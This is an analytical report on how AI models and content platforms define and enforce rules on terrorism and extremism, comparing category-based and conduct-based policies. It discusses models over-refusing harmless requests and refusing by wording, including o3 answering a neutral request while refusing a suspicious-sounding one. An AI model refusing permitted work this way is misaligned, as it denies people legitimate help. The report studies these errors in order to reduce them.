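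*Beyond the pale* (Nikolaev and Mattheis, 2026) compared three written definitions of extremism. The British government's definition covers ideologies based on violence, hatred or intolerance that aim to destroy other people's rights or replace liberal democracy. The researcher Berger defines extremism as the belief that a group's success always requires hostile action against outsiders. Schmid lists traits such as intolerance, hostility to democracy and a readiness to use violence. Four open models applied each definition to 200,000 documents from Dolma, a public collection of training text, and flagged the following numbers of documents.

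| Model | Berger's definition | Schmid's definition | British government's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,356 | 1,058 | 587 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 373 | 680 | 519 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 367 | 329 | 315 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 301 | 205 | 195 |

With the British definition, Llama flagged three times as many documents as Gemma. A company that kept its definition but changed its model could therefore enforce a very different rule. The two newer models, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma, agreed more closely, and the choice of definition affected their results less.

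Mattheis, who studies extremist speech, then read 30 documents that both Gemma and a second model had flagged, ten for each definition. She judged 10 of the 30 to be extremist, five found with the British definition, three with Schmid's and two with Berger's. Six others contained hate speech without extremist narratives. She used her own criteria, and some of those six may well fit Berger's definition, so not all of them are clear mistakes. The four news articles in the sample are clearer mistakes, since reporting on an extremist group isn't extremism under any of the definitions. The sample is tiny, and the researchers had no good way to estimate how many extremist documents the models missed.

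A written definition is therefore worth having, but a company can't assume that a model will follow it. The company has to check the model's decisions on cases its own experts agree on, and repeat the check when it changes models.

### Grading the answer instead of the request

Another approach is to make the decision depend less on the request. OpenAI's safe-completion training, which Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, scores the model's answer for safety and helpfulness, each from 0 to 1, and multiplies the two:

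reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose someone asks how car thieves work. Step-by-step instructions might score 0 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.1. A general overview of well-known methods might score 1 for safety and 0.6 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.6, the highest of the three. Under the older method, the reward depended on whether the model had correctly refused, so it was important to guess the user's intent from the wording.

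OpenAI's o3, trained by the older method, received two requests for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic device. It fully answered the neutrally worded request and refused the one that sounded more suspicious. GPT-5, which had safe-completion training, responded to the neutral request by withholding the details and offering safer help.

To isolate the effect of safe-completion training, Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matched models and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users. The training made answers safer when the user's intent was unclear. Safety stayed about the same when the intent was plainly harmless or harmful, apart from a small decline on openly malicious requests about illegal acts. GPT-5's share of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher than o3's for requests with unclear intent and 10 points higher for malicious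 ones, though the two models also differ in many other ways.

The results are weaker evidence about over-refusal, because the researchers rated how helpful the safe answers were but didn't report how many harmless requests each model refused. Helpfulness rose slightly for harmless and ambiguous requests. It rose by more than a point on a four-point scale for malicious ones, where the model had learned to explain and redirect instead of just declining. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy compared the matched models' answers to 2,000 requests about illegal behavior. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the other model's.

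Wording still affects refusals under this method. If a user states an intention to cause harm, OpenAI's policy requires the model to refuse even general information it would otherwise provide.

The reported categories were illegal activity, erotic content, hate and sensitive information. None was specifically about terrorism or extremism, so the results don't show how the method handles a contested term. The method might help the student in the first section, because the model could present the reasons as the movement's own and leave out any call to support it. But the safety score comes from a grader that applies OpenAI's policy. If that grader treats a neutral summary as promotion, training will discourage summaries, whatever words the student used.

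### Training a model to reason about the policy

OpenAI's reasoning models learn its policies through a method called deliberative alignment. During training, a model receives a request with the relevant policy and an instruction to consult it. OpenAI records the model's reasoning and answer, and another model with access to the policy removes examples with unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains on the request, reasoning and answer without the policy text, so the trained model has to recall the policy and reason about it from memory.

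This should weaken the link between words and refusals because the model sees why a request breaks a rule, as well as the fact that it does. Naming the requested act helped in *Refuse without Refusal* for much the same reason. However, the method isn't enough by itself, because a model can only apply a policy correctly if something prompts it to consider the policy. o3 had learned this way, but in the published excerpts of its reasoning from the pyrotechnics example, it cited the policy when the request sounded suspicious and treated the neutral request as an ordinary technical problem.

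Yuan and colleagues don't measure how policy reasoning alone affects over-refusal or under-refusal, since safe-completion training builds on it. They also don't report separate results for contested political terms. The model learns the policy during training, so a company that changes its definition of terrorism would have to retrain the model or explain the change in the model's instructions.

### Classifiers that read the policy

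A safety classifier that takes its policy as input each time it runs avoids that delay, because the operator can edit the rules without retraining.

It is difficult to make a classifier use the text it receives instead of the categories it learned. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) try to do this with what they call contradictory example training, which is meant to teach a small model to interpret policies instead of memorizing one. The same post may break one platform's rules and be allowed on another, so a model that has memorized a single answer will be wrong for one of them. They report accuracy equal to or better than that of much larger models in seven areas, which include hate speech and violent threats but not terrorism or extremism.

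Other systems leave more of the choice to the operator. *SingGuard* (2026) presents a classifier with a built-in category for politically sensitive content, which operators can narrow, expand or replace. *Jev-Guard* (2026) describes a classifier that selects the applicable policy from a tree and then applies it. This classifier judged 93.7% of 7,033 test cases correctly, but that figure does not separate over-flagging from under-flagging.

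Accuracy is much lower when a classifier must identify exactly which rules a conversation breaks. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the word study, tested this with 1,000 conversations and three policies for each. The first policy contains rules that a reader can check independently. The second adds exceptions and conditions, and the third expresses similar rules through invented concepts that the policy itself defines. The table shows how often each model found all the broken rules, of which there were usually five to seven.

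| Policy | GPT-5.5, whole policy | gpt-oss-safeguard 120B, whole policy | gpt-oss-safeguard 120B, one rule at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | 54.0% | 38.6% | 46.5% |
| With exceptions and conditions | 35.3% | 2.0% | 42.3% |
| With invented concepts | 12.9% | 0.2% | 8.0% |

OpenAI's public classifier, gpt-oss-safeguard, almost never got the whole set right once a policy had exceptions, but it did much better when the researchers gave it one rule at a time with the relevant context. A company with a long policy could do the same, but it would have to run many more checks. Extra reasoning also helped GPT-5.5 with the harder policies. However, *LPG* (2026) reports that classifiers with explicit reasoning ran more than ten times slower, a serious drawback for a service that has to check each message before replying.

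The low scores in the last row matter for contested terms because a company that defines "terrorism" in terms of certain acts is asking the classifier to replace a familiar concept with the company's own. An entirely invented concept is an extreme version of that task, so a classifier would probably score higher than 12.9% on a redefined term. But the Caltech results suggest that a familiar word creates a different problem, because the model already has a meaning for it.

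*SafePyramid* doesn't include terrorism or extremism among its ten subjects, and its scores don't separate the two kinds of error. Evidence on a contested political term comes from the two studies of extremist texts, which also gave general models a definition in the prompt. Only Dong and colleagues counted both kinds of error, and they used 200 posts and models from 2023.

*SafePyramid* reports that even GPT-5.5 sometimes reacted to alarming words in a conversation without checking who had made the claim or whether the speaker had rejected it. It could treat a chatbot that reported or denied a view as having endorsed it. This mistake would be familiar to the student, since a summary of an armed movement's reasons consists almost entirely of other people's claims.

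## What would a rule about conduct look like, and where would it fail?

A company could describe the acts it forbids instead of naming a political category, as states did in their treaties on hijacking, hostage-taking and bombing. Such a rule applies no matter who commits the act or what anyone calls them. In many cases, though not all, the company would not have to decide who is a terrorist.

### A sample clause

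No company uses the following wording, but it shows what such a rule has to contain.

> Do not use the model to plan, carry out, pay for, recruit for or urge an attack intended to kill or seriously injure people. This applies when the conversation gives good reason to believe both that the user wants such an attack, or knows that the answer will be used for one, and that the answer would make the attack easier or more likely. It applies to every attacker, whatever their cause.

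The clause has four elements, and each involves a choice that a company could make differently.

A rule about conduct would cover planning, carrying out, paying for, recruiting for or urging an attack. It would not cover explaining or praising a past attack. A company that doesn't want its model to write a song celebrating a massacre would have to add a sentence to the rule, which could say "celebrating the killing of people" instead of "praising a terrorist group".

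The clause covers harm to anyone, including soldiers. If it protected only civilians, as the 1999 financing convention largely does, the model could help rebels plan an ambush on an army patrol. Protecting everyone also stops the model from helping a national army plan an air strike, so a company with military customers would have to write and defend an exemption. The clause doesn't cover damage to property. Anthropic already has a separate rule against helping to destroy or disrupt power grids, water treatment plants and similar systems, which doesn't mention any political category.

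A model has to judge the user's apparent intent from the conversation. A named target, a date or a stated wish to hurt someone is evidence of intent, but the word "revolution" by itself is not.

The last element is how much the model's help adds to what a web search would find, which Tech Against Terrorism measured in its pilot. An answer about jumping a motorcycle would rarely add much. For the most dangerous information, a company should drop the intent element, because a model can't check what users say about themselves. Anthropic's rule on biological and chemical weapons, for example, doesn't depend on why the user wants to design one.

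### Six requests under two rules

For comparison, a category-based rule might read "Do not promote terrorism or support a terrorist group", with reviewers treating a group as terrorist if a government has officially called it one. The table compares the results with what most people would want from either rule, which is to prevent attacks without blocking harmless work.

| Request | Category-based rule | Conduct-based clause |
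|---|---|---|
| A history essay on the armed wing of the African National Congress | May wrongly catch it, if explaining the group's reasons counts as promotion | Allows it |
| A leaflet for a lawful protest by a group that one state has banned | Wrongly catches it in every other state | Allows it, even where the ban makes it a crime |
| Attack planning by someone with no stated cause | Misses it | Catches it |
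| A translation of a listed group's ceasefire offer | Wrongly catches it | Allows it |
| A recruitment post for an armed group that mentions no violence | Catches it if a government has listed the group, and otherwise misses it | Misses it unless the reviewer knows what the recruits will do |
| A fundraising page for a banned group's clinic | Catches it | Allows it, even where sending the money is a crime |

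South Africa's government banned the African National Congress (ANC) in 1960. The ANC's armed wing began a sabotage campaign the next year, and in 1983 its car bomb outside the air force headquarters in Pretoria killed 19 people. The United States kept some terrorism-related travel restrictions on ANC members, including Nelson Mandela, until 2008. A competent student essay on this history has to give the movement's reasons for taking up arms. Under the category-based rule, whether the essay is allowed depends on what counts as promotion and whether an old designation still applies. The clause allows it in either case, because the essay doesn't help anyone carry out an attack.

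The attack planner, by contrast, has no group or cause, so a rule on terrorism doesn't clearly apply to him. The large developers' general bans on violence, which already describe conduct, would cover him. Adding the clause would therefore change little for the most dangerous requests. It would mainly affect the essay, the leaflet and the translation, if the company also removed the category-based rule.

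The clause does worst on the last two requests, because it allows a recruitment post that could lead to killings and a fundraising page that could put the user in prison.

### What happened when Meta stopped banning a word

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has already tried replacing a rule based on the word "shaheed" with one that also depends on context. "Shaheed" is an Arabic term usually translated as "martyr". It is also a personal name, and speakers of many languages use it for soldiers, accident victims and people killed in air strikes. New Zealand's government used the plural for the victims of the Christchurch mosque shootings.

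Meta banned "shaheed" only in posts that applied it to someone on the company's list of dangerous individuals, because it assumed that the word always expressed praise. The list is secret, but it includes everyone on several American government lists, drug traffickers among them. Meta allowed no exceptions for journalism, neutral discussion or condemnation, and it punished each violation with a "severe strike", which can lead quickly to suspension. It told the Oversight Board that "shaheed" probably caused more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. An internal review that began in 2020 had ended without agreement, so Meta (2023) asked the Board for advice.

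The Oversight Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”*, published in March 2024, gives examples of content this rule would remove. One is a complaint about the state of a local road, if the road's name includes "shaheed" before a listed person's name. Another is a government's press release confirming a listed person's death. A third is a human rights defender's post that describes the unlawful execution of a listed man and calls him "shaheed".

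The Board advised Meta to stop treating the word "shaheed" as a violation by itself. It said Meta should remove a post that calls a listed person "shaheed" only if the post breaks another rule, for instance by defending the person's killings, or contains one of three signals of violence. The signals are a picture of a weapon, a statement of intent to use or carry one (or a call to do so), and a reference to an attack that Meta has designated. Even then, news reports, neutral discussion and condemnation should stay up. The Board insisted on this exception because news outlets, in Pakistan for example, often show a dead militant holding a gun.

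After the attacks of 7 October 2023, the Board delayed its opinion and commissioned a study of how people were using the word. Only two of the more than 12,000 public posts studied supported Hamas. This is good evidence that the word usually isn't praise for terrorists, but it can't show how often the ban removed harmless posts. The researchers couldn't see posts that Meta had already removed, and the old rule allowed nearly all the posts they did see, because those posts described Palestinian casualties without mentioning a listed person or group.

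Some Board members disagreed with the advice. A few wanted to keep the ban because terrorist groups use the word to glorify killers, which can help them recruit. Others thought there was too little data on either harm or wrongful removals, and preferred to err on the side of safety. CyberWell's *Shaheed*, a response from an organization that monitors antisemitism online, also treats the advice as loosening the rules on glorifying violence.

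Meta had originally proposed six signals, so it tested the Board's shorter list of three on real posts from several countries. In its *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* (2024), Meta reported in July that the three signals captured the most potentially harmful content without disproportionately affecting speech. It published no figures from the test. According to its report on the second half of 2024, Meta had revised its reviewers' instructions by October and planned to change its public rules in 2025.

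The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* (2025) contains the only published measurement of the result. It compares March to August 2024 with October 2024 to April 2025, using 31,498 posts that contained the word and had more than 50,000 views. The number of such posts per day rose by 19.5%. People may have used the word more freely once Meta stopped punishing it. But the comparison has no control group, and Israel killed the leaders of Hezbollah and Hamas within weeks of the change, which would have led to many more of these posts under any rule that allowed them. The comparison also counts posts about anyone, listed or not, and doesn't separate mourning from praise for an attack. So the change probably allowed more speech, but there is no good evidence on whether it also allowed more harm.

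### The same signals, applied to "antifa"

Two years later Meta applied a similar rule to a different word, with much broader signals. The Intercept's *Facebook and Instagram Tighten Censorship Rules for Saying “Antifa”* (2026) reports that, according to internal documents, a post containing "antifa" may break the rules if it also contains a "threat signal". Antifa, short for "antifascist", is a movement with no central organization. President Trump designated it a domestic terrorist organization in September 2025.

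| Signal | Board's advice on "shaheed" | Meta's rule on "antifa" |
|---|---|---|
| Picture of a weapon | Keep | Included |
| Intent to carry or use a weapon | Keep | Included, for instance bringing one to an event |
| Military language | Drop as too broad | Included |
| Arson, looting or property damage | Drop as too broad | Included |
| Real incidents of violence | Limit to attacks that Meta has designated | Included, even historic wars |

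The Board had rejected or narrowed the last three signals because they would cover too much content if reviewers applied them in every context. The Intercept points out that the new rule, read literally, could restrict a post that compares today's antifascists with the soldiers of the Second World War. The rule could also restrict a student's essay on Antifaschistische Aktion, the German movement of 1932 that gave antifa its name, because any account of German politics in that year has to mention street violence.

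A company that wrote this rule could say that its AI model no longer refuses because of a word, even though the word would still decide many cases. Ordinary references to war or vandalism would count as violations when they wouldn't in a post about anything else. A signal should therefore be something that would worry a reviewer in a post about any movement, such as a plan to bring a rifle to a march. A mention of Stalingrad wouldn't qualify.

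### "Violence", "incitement" and "support" are disputed too

A rule about conduct rather than categories replaces one set of contested words with another. People disagree about whether smashing a window is violence and whether a slogan calling for resistance "by any means" incites it. Even a detailed definition leaves room for disagreement. Meta's current policy, *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals*, forbids celebrating a listed group's violence as an achievement. One of its examples is the statement that Hizbul Mujahideen, a militant group, is winning the war for an independent Kashmir. A supporter might write that sentence, but so might an Indian general who is pessimistic about the war.

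Disputes about conduct can be much narrower, however. The sample clause avoids the word "violence" and refers to killing and serious injury, which people mostly agree on. In the Israeli survey described earlier, many participants called a court petition terrorism, but they would have struggled to call it an attempt to kill somebody.

"Urge" is harder to apply, but international standards offer some help. The Oversight Board cites a UN expert's 2011 test, under which a state may restrict speech on national security grounds only if the speaker intends to incite imminent violence, the speech is likely to incite it, and there is a direct and immediate connection between the speech and the violence. A company can reasonably be stricter than a state, because declining to write a speech is less serious than jailing the speaker. But it can still ask its reviewers these narrower questions, which they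 can answer without agreeing on who is a terrorist.

### Recruitment and propaganda depend on who benefits

A post that invites young men to defend their homeland and promises them dignity and brotherhood could come from a national army or from a militia that massacres villagers. A rule that looks only at what the text describes will treat both cases alike, even though the harm is very different. This is the most serious problem for a conduct-based rule, because much of what armed groups want from a language model is probably text of this kind.

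The best reply is to count the group's conduct as part of the facts. The sample clause covers recruiting for an attack, so a reviewer should ask what the recruits are going to do. If the militia has been killing villagers, the post helps it kill more of them, whether or not any government has listed it. The clause can then apply to an unlisted militia without applying to a movement that gave up its weapons years ago but is still listed.

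The clause depends heavily on knowing what a group does, and the user has no reason to supply facts that the model lacks. Besides official lists, reviewers can use court judgments and reports by human rights investigators, which often explain what the group did. If the model knows nothing about a group, both the clause and a list will miss some recruitment posts.

Some propaganda would get past both kinds of rule. Czerwinsky and Macdonald (2026), in *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors*, warn that AI-generated extremist content often falls below the thresholds that companies and regulators use. Many of those thresholds depend on obvious names and slogans, a weakness of category-based rules. Others depend on a narrow set of explicit harms, such as attack planning and direct incitement, a weakness the sample clause shares. The clause would allow a steady supply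 of jokes and stories that make a minority look contemptible, as long as none of them led toward an attack. Companies usually deal with such material under rules on hateful content, which they would still need.

### Some laws name the group and not the act

A company can't always ignore a group's legal status. American law makes it a crime to knowingly give "material support" to a foreign terrorist organization on the government's list. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court explained that the term covers expert advice but not "medicine or religious materials".

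The plaintiffs in that case wanted to help two listed groups, the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) and Sri Lanka's Tamil Tigers, with peaceful activities. They planned, for example, to teach PKK members how to use international law to settle disputes. The Court held, by six votes to three, that Congress could forbid this. The main reason, according to EBSCO's *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, was that even help with peacemaking can free up a group's resources for violence. The Court also held that the law doesn't require prosecutors to prove that the defendant meant to further the group's illegal activities, according to JURIST's *Supreme Court upholds law criminalizing material support for terror organizations* (2010).

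The sample clause conflicts with this law because it calls for refusal only if there is some sign that the user wants an attack or knows the answer will serve one, and only if the answer would make an attack more likely. Suppose an American who only wants to help children asks for a page to raise money for a listed group's clinic. The clause would allow the page, but the law would prohibit it because the law's exception covers medicine and not the money to buy it.

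A company therefore has to obey the law separately, but *Holder* gives it no reason to base its whole policy on the list. The ruling concerned help that people give to a listed group or in coordination with it. It left people free to write and speak about the group independently, even in its favor, so the ban does not cover historians, journalists or unaffiliated campaigners.

In March 2025 the PKK, which was still on the American list, declared a ceasefire in its war with Turkey. A reporter who translated the statement for a newspaper was doing ordinary journalism, while a translator who worked for the PKK might have been providing it with a service. The original text and the translation could be identical in both cases. The legal difference depends on whom the translator works for, so a model asked to translate the statement should do so unless the user makes clear that the work is for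 the group.

The Court's reasoning about freed resources can also support a rule about conduct. Money given for a group's clinic can free its other money for rifles, whatever the donor intends, so a company might decide not to raise funds for any group that is currently killing civilians. That would be a defensible addition to the clause. The reasoning is much less convincing for a translated ceasefire offer, which the group could produce with few resources and which could save lives.

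### Judging intent is less predictable than checking a list

Reviewers will agree less often on what a stranger intends than on whether a name is on a list. This was a large part of Meta's concern about "shaheed". One option Meta considered would have required reviewers to establish first that a post was journalism, neutral discussion or condemnation, and it expected this to take far more human review and produce more errors.

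A simple calculation shows how errors accumulate under the sample clause. Suppose a reviewer judges each of the four elements correctly 95% of the time, and mistakes on one don't affect the others. A request that meets all four is caught only if the reviewer gets every element right:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

About a fifth of the forbidden requests would get through. But the reviewer would wrongly refuse a request that fails two of the elements only about 0.2% of the time (0.05² × 0.95²), and the history essay fails at least two. Adding conditions to a rule therefore reduces over-refusals but increases under-refusals. A company can partly correct for the under-refusals by requiring less evidence of intent as the possible harm grows.

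The *SafePyramid* tests showed that automated reviewers have particular trouble with conditions, so a company that adopts a clause like this one should probably have its classifier check each element separately.

Predictability is also worth less when the predictable answer is wrong, and Meta's old rule would remove the complaint about the road every time. The list made decisions predictable only for Meta's reviewers, because users couldn't see it. SMEX, a digital rights organization based in Lebanon, criticized Meta for still keeping its lists of groups and banned terms secret. Users might find a conduct rule with a few dozen published examples easier to predict than a secret list, even if reviewers found it harder to apply.

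Unlike Meta's reviewers, an AI model can ask who the translation is for, or write the essay so that it attributes each claim to the person who made it. A reviewer sees a finished post, and Meta's policy is to remove it if the intention is unclear. Users can lie when the model asks, but a lie gains them very little if they want a leaflet or an essay.

### Combining conduct with a list

A company can combine a rule about conduct with a list of named groups, as Meta's current policy does. The policy defines a terrorist organization mainly by conduct, as a nonstate actor that plans serious harm to civilians in order to coerce or intimidate, for a political, religious or ideological aim. It also covers every group and person on the US government's terrorist lists.

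The policy also has a second tier for armed groups that fight soldiers but don't intentionally target civilians. Meta removes praise of violence by groups in either tier and forbids fundraising and recruitment for them. For the first tier, it also removes passing references whose purpose isn't clear, and direct quotations of a group's statements unless the user adds a caption that reports, discusses or condemns them. Meta would therefore remove a ceasefire offer posted without comment if a first-tier group had written it, but could leave it up if a second-tier group had. The tiers separate rebels who ambush patrols from those who bomb markets, which Facebook's 2018 definition didn't do.

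In this design the list still overrides conduct when the two conflict. Under the rules Meta described in 2024, it won't consider removing a group from its own list while the United States designates that group, however peaceful it has become. This policy would have treated the African National Congress as a terrorist organization for as long as the United States did. Meta used its removal process fewer than ten times in 2022.

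A better combination would apply the conduct-based clause to everyone and use the list only for what the law requires. A separate annex would name the groups that the company may not legally provide with certain services.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Group | Name and known aliases |
| Legal basis | The law and the official list that includes the group |
| Where it applies | Everywhere, or only in the country whose law it is |
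| What the model won't do | Raise money or provide services for the group |
| What the model will still do | History, news, translation for readers, criticism and independent argument |
| Last checked | Date |

Under this design, the model would decline to write the fundraising page for the clinic and could explain why. It would write the protest leaflet unless a local ban forbade it. The annex would not apply to the history essay. If a government removed a group from its list, the company would delete the entry, but the conduct clause would still apply to any attacks the group planned.

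Such an annex should restrict little, but it may name many groups, since the American list alone has dozens. An American company would have to apply that list to users abroad too, so it would still deny some services to people in countries that don't regard a group as terrorist. Those users could at least see from the annex which government's decision was responsible.

Meta has objected to publishing its own list, arguing that this could make enforcement less effective and put employees at risk. CasaPound, an Italian far-right party, took the company to court after finding out it was on the list. These are real problems when a company makes its own accusations, but they matter much less for an annex that only repeats what governments have already published.

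Czerwinsky and Macdonald's recommendations, which the research network VOX-Pol published in October 2026, seem at first to conflict with a rule about conduct. They want AI developers to pay more attention to categories of extremist. In their research, jihadists, the extreme right, violent misogynists and nihilists (whose violence may serve no political program) used the same AI capabilities in different ways. They argue that a generic category of "violent extremist content" hides these differences. They also argue that developers should test their models against each kind of threat and publish information about the tests.

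A company can organize its tests by type of attacker and still use a conduct-based rule, which judges each request by what it would help someone do. Violent nihilists are a good argument for such a rule, because a definition of terrorism that requires a political aim may not cover them. Specialists would know which phrases and images a particular movement uses when it is serious about violence, which could help a reviewer judge intent.

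They also recommend regular channels through which AI companies, social media platforms and outside researchers can share signs of extremist activity. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body, set up a group for this in early 2026. Sharing could help catch attackers who spread their questions over several services, but it could also spread mistakes. If one company had shared "shaheed" as a sign of extremism in 2022, others might have copied the error, and a correction at the first company wouldn't have reached them automatically. Like entries in the annex, shared entries would need a stated reason and the date somebody last checked them.
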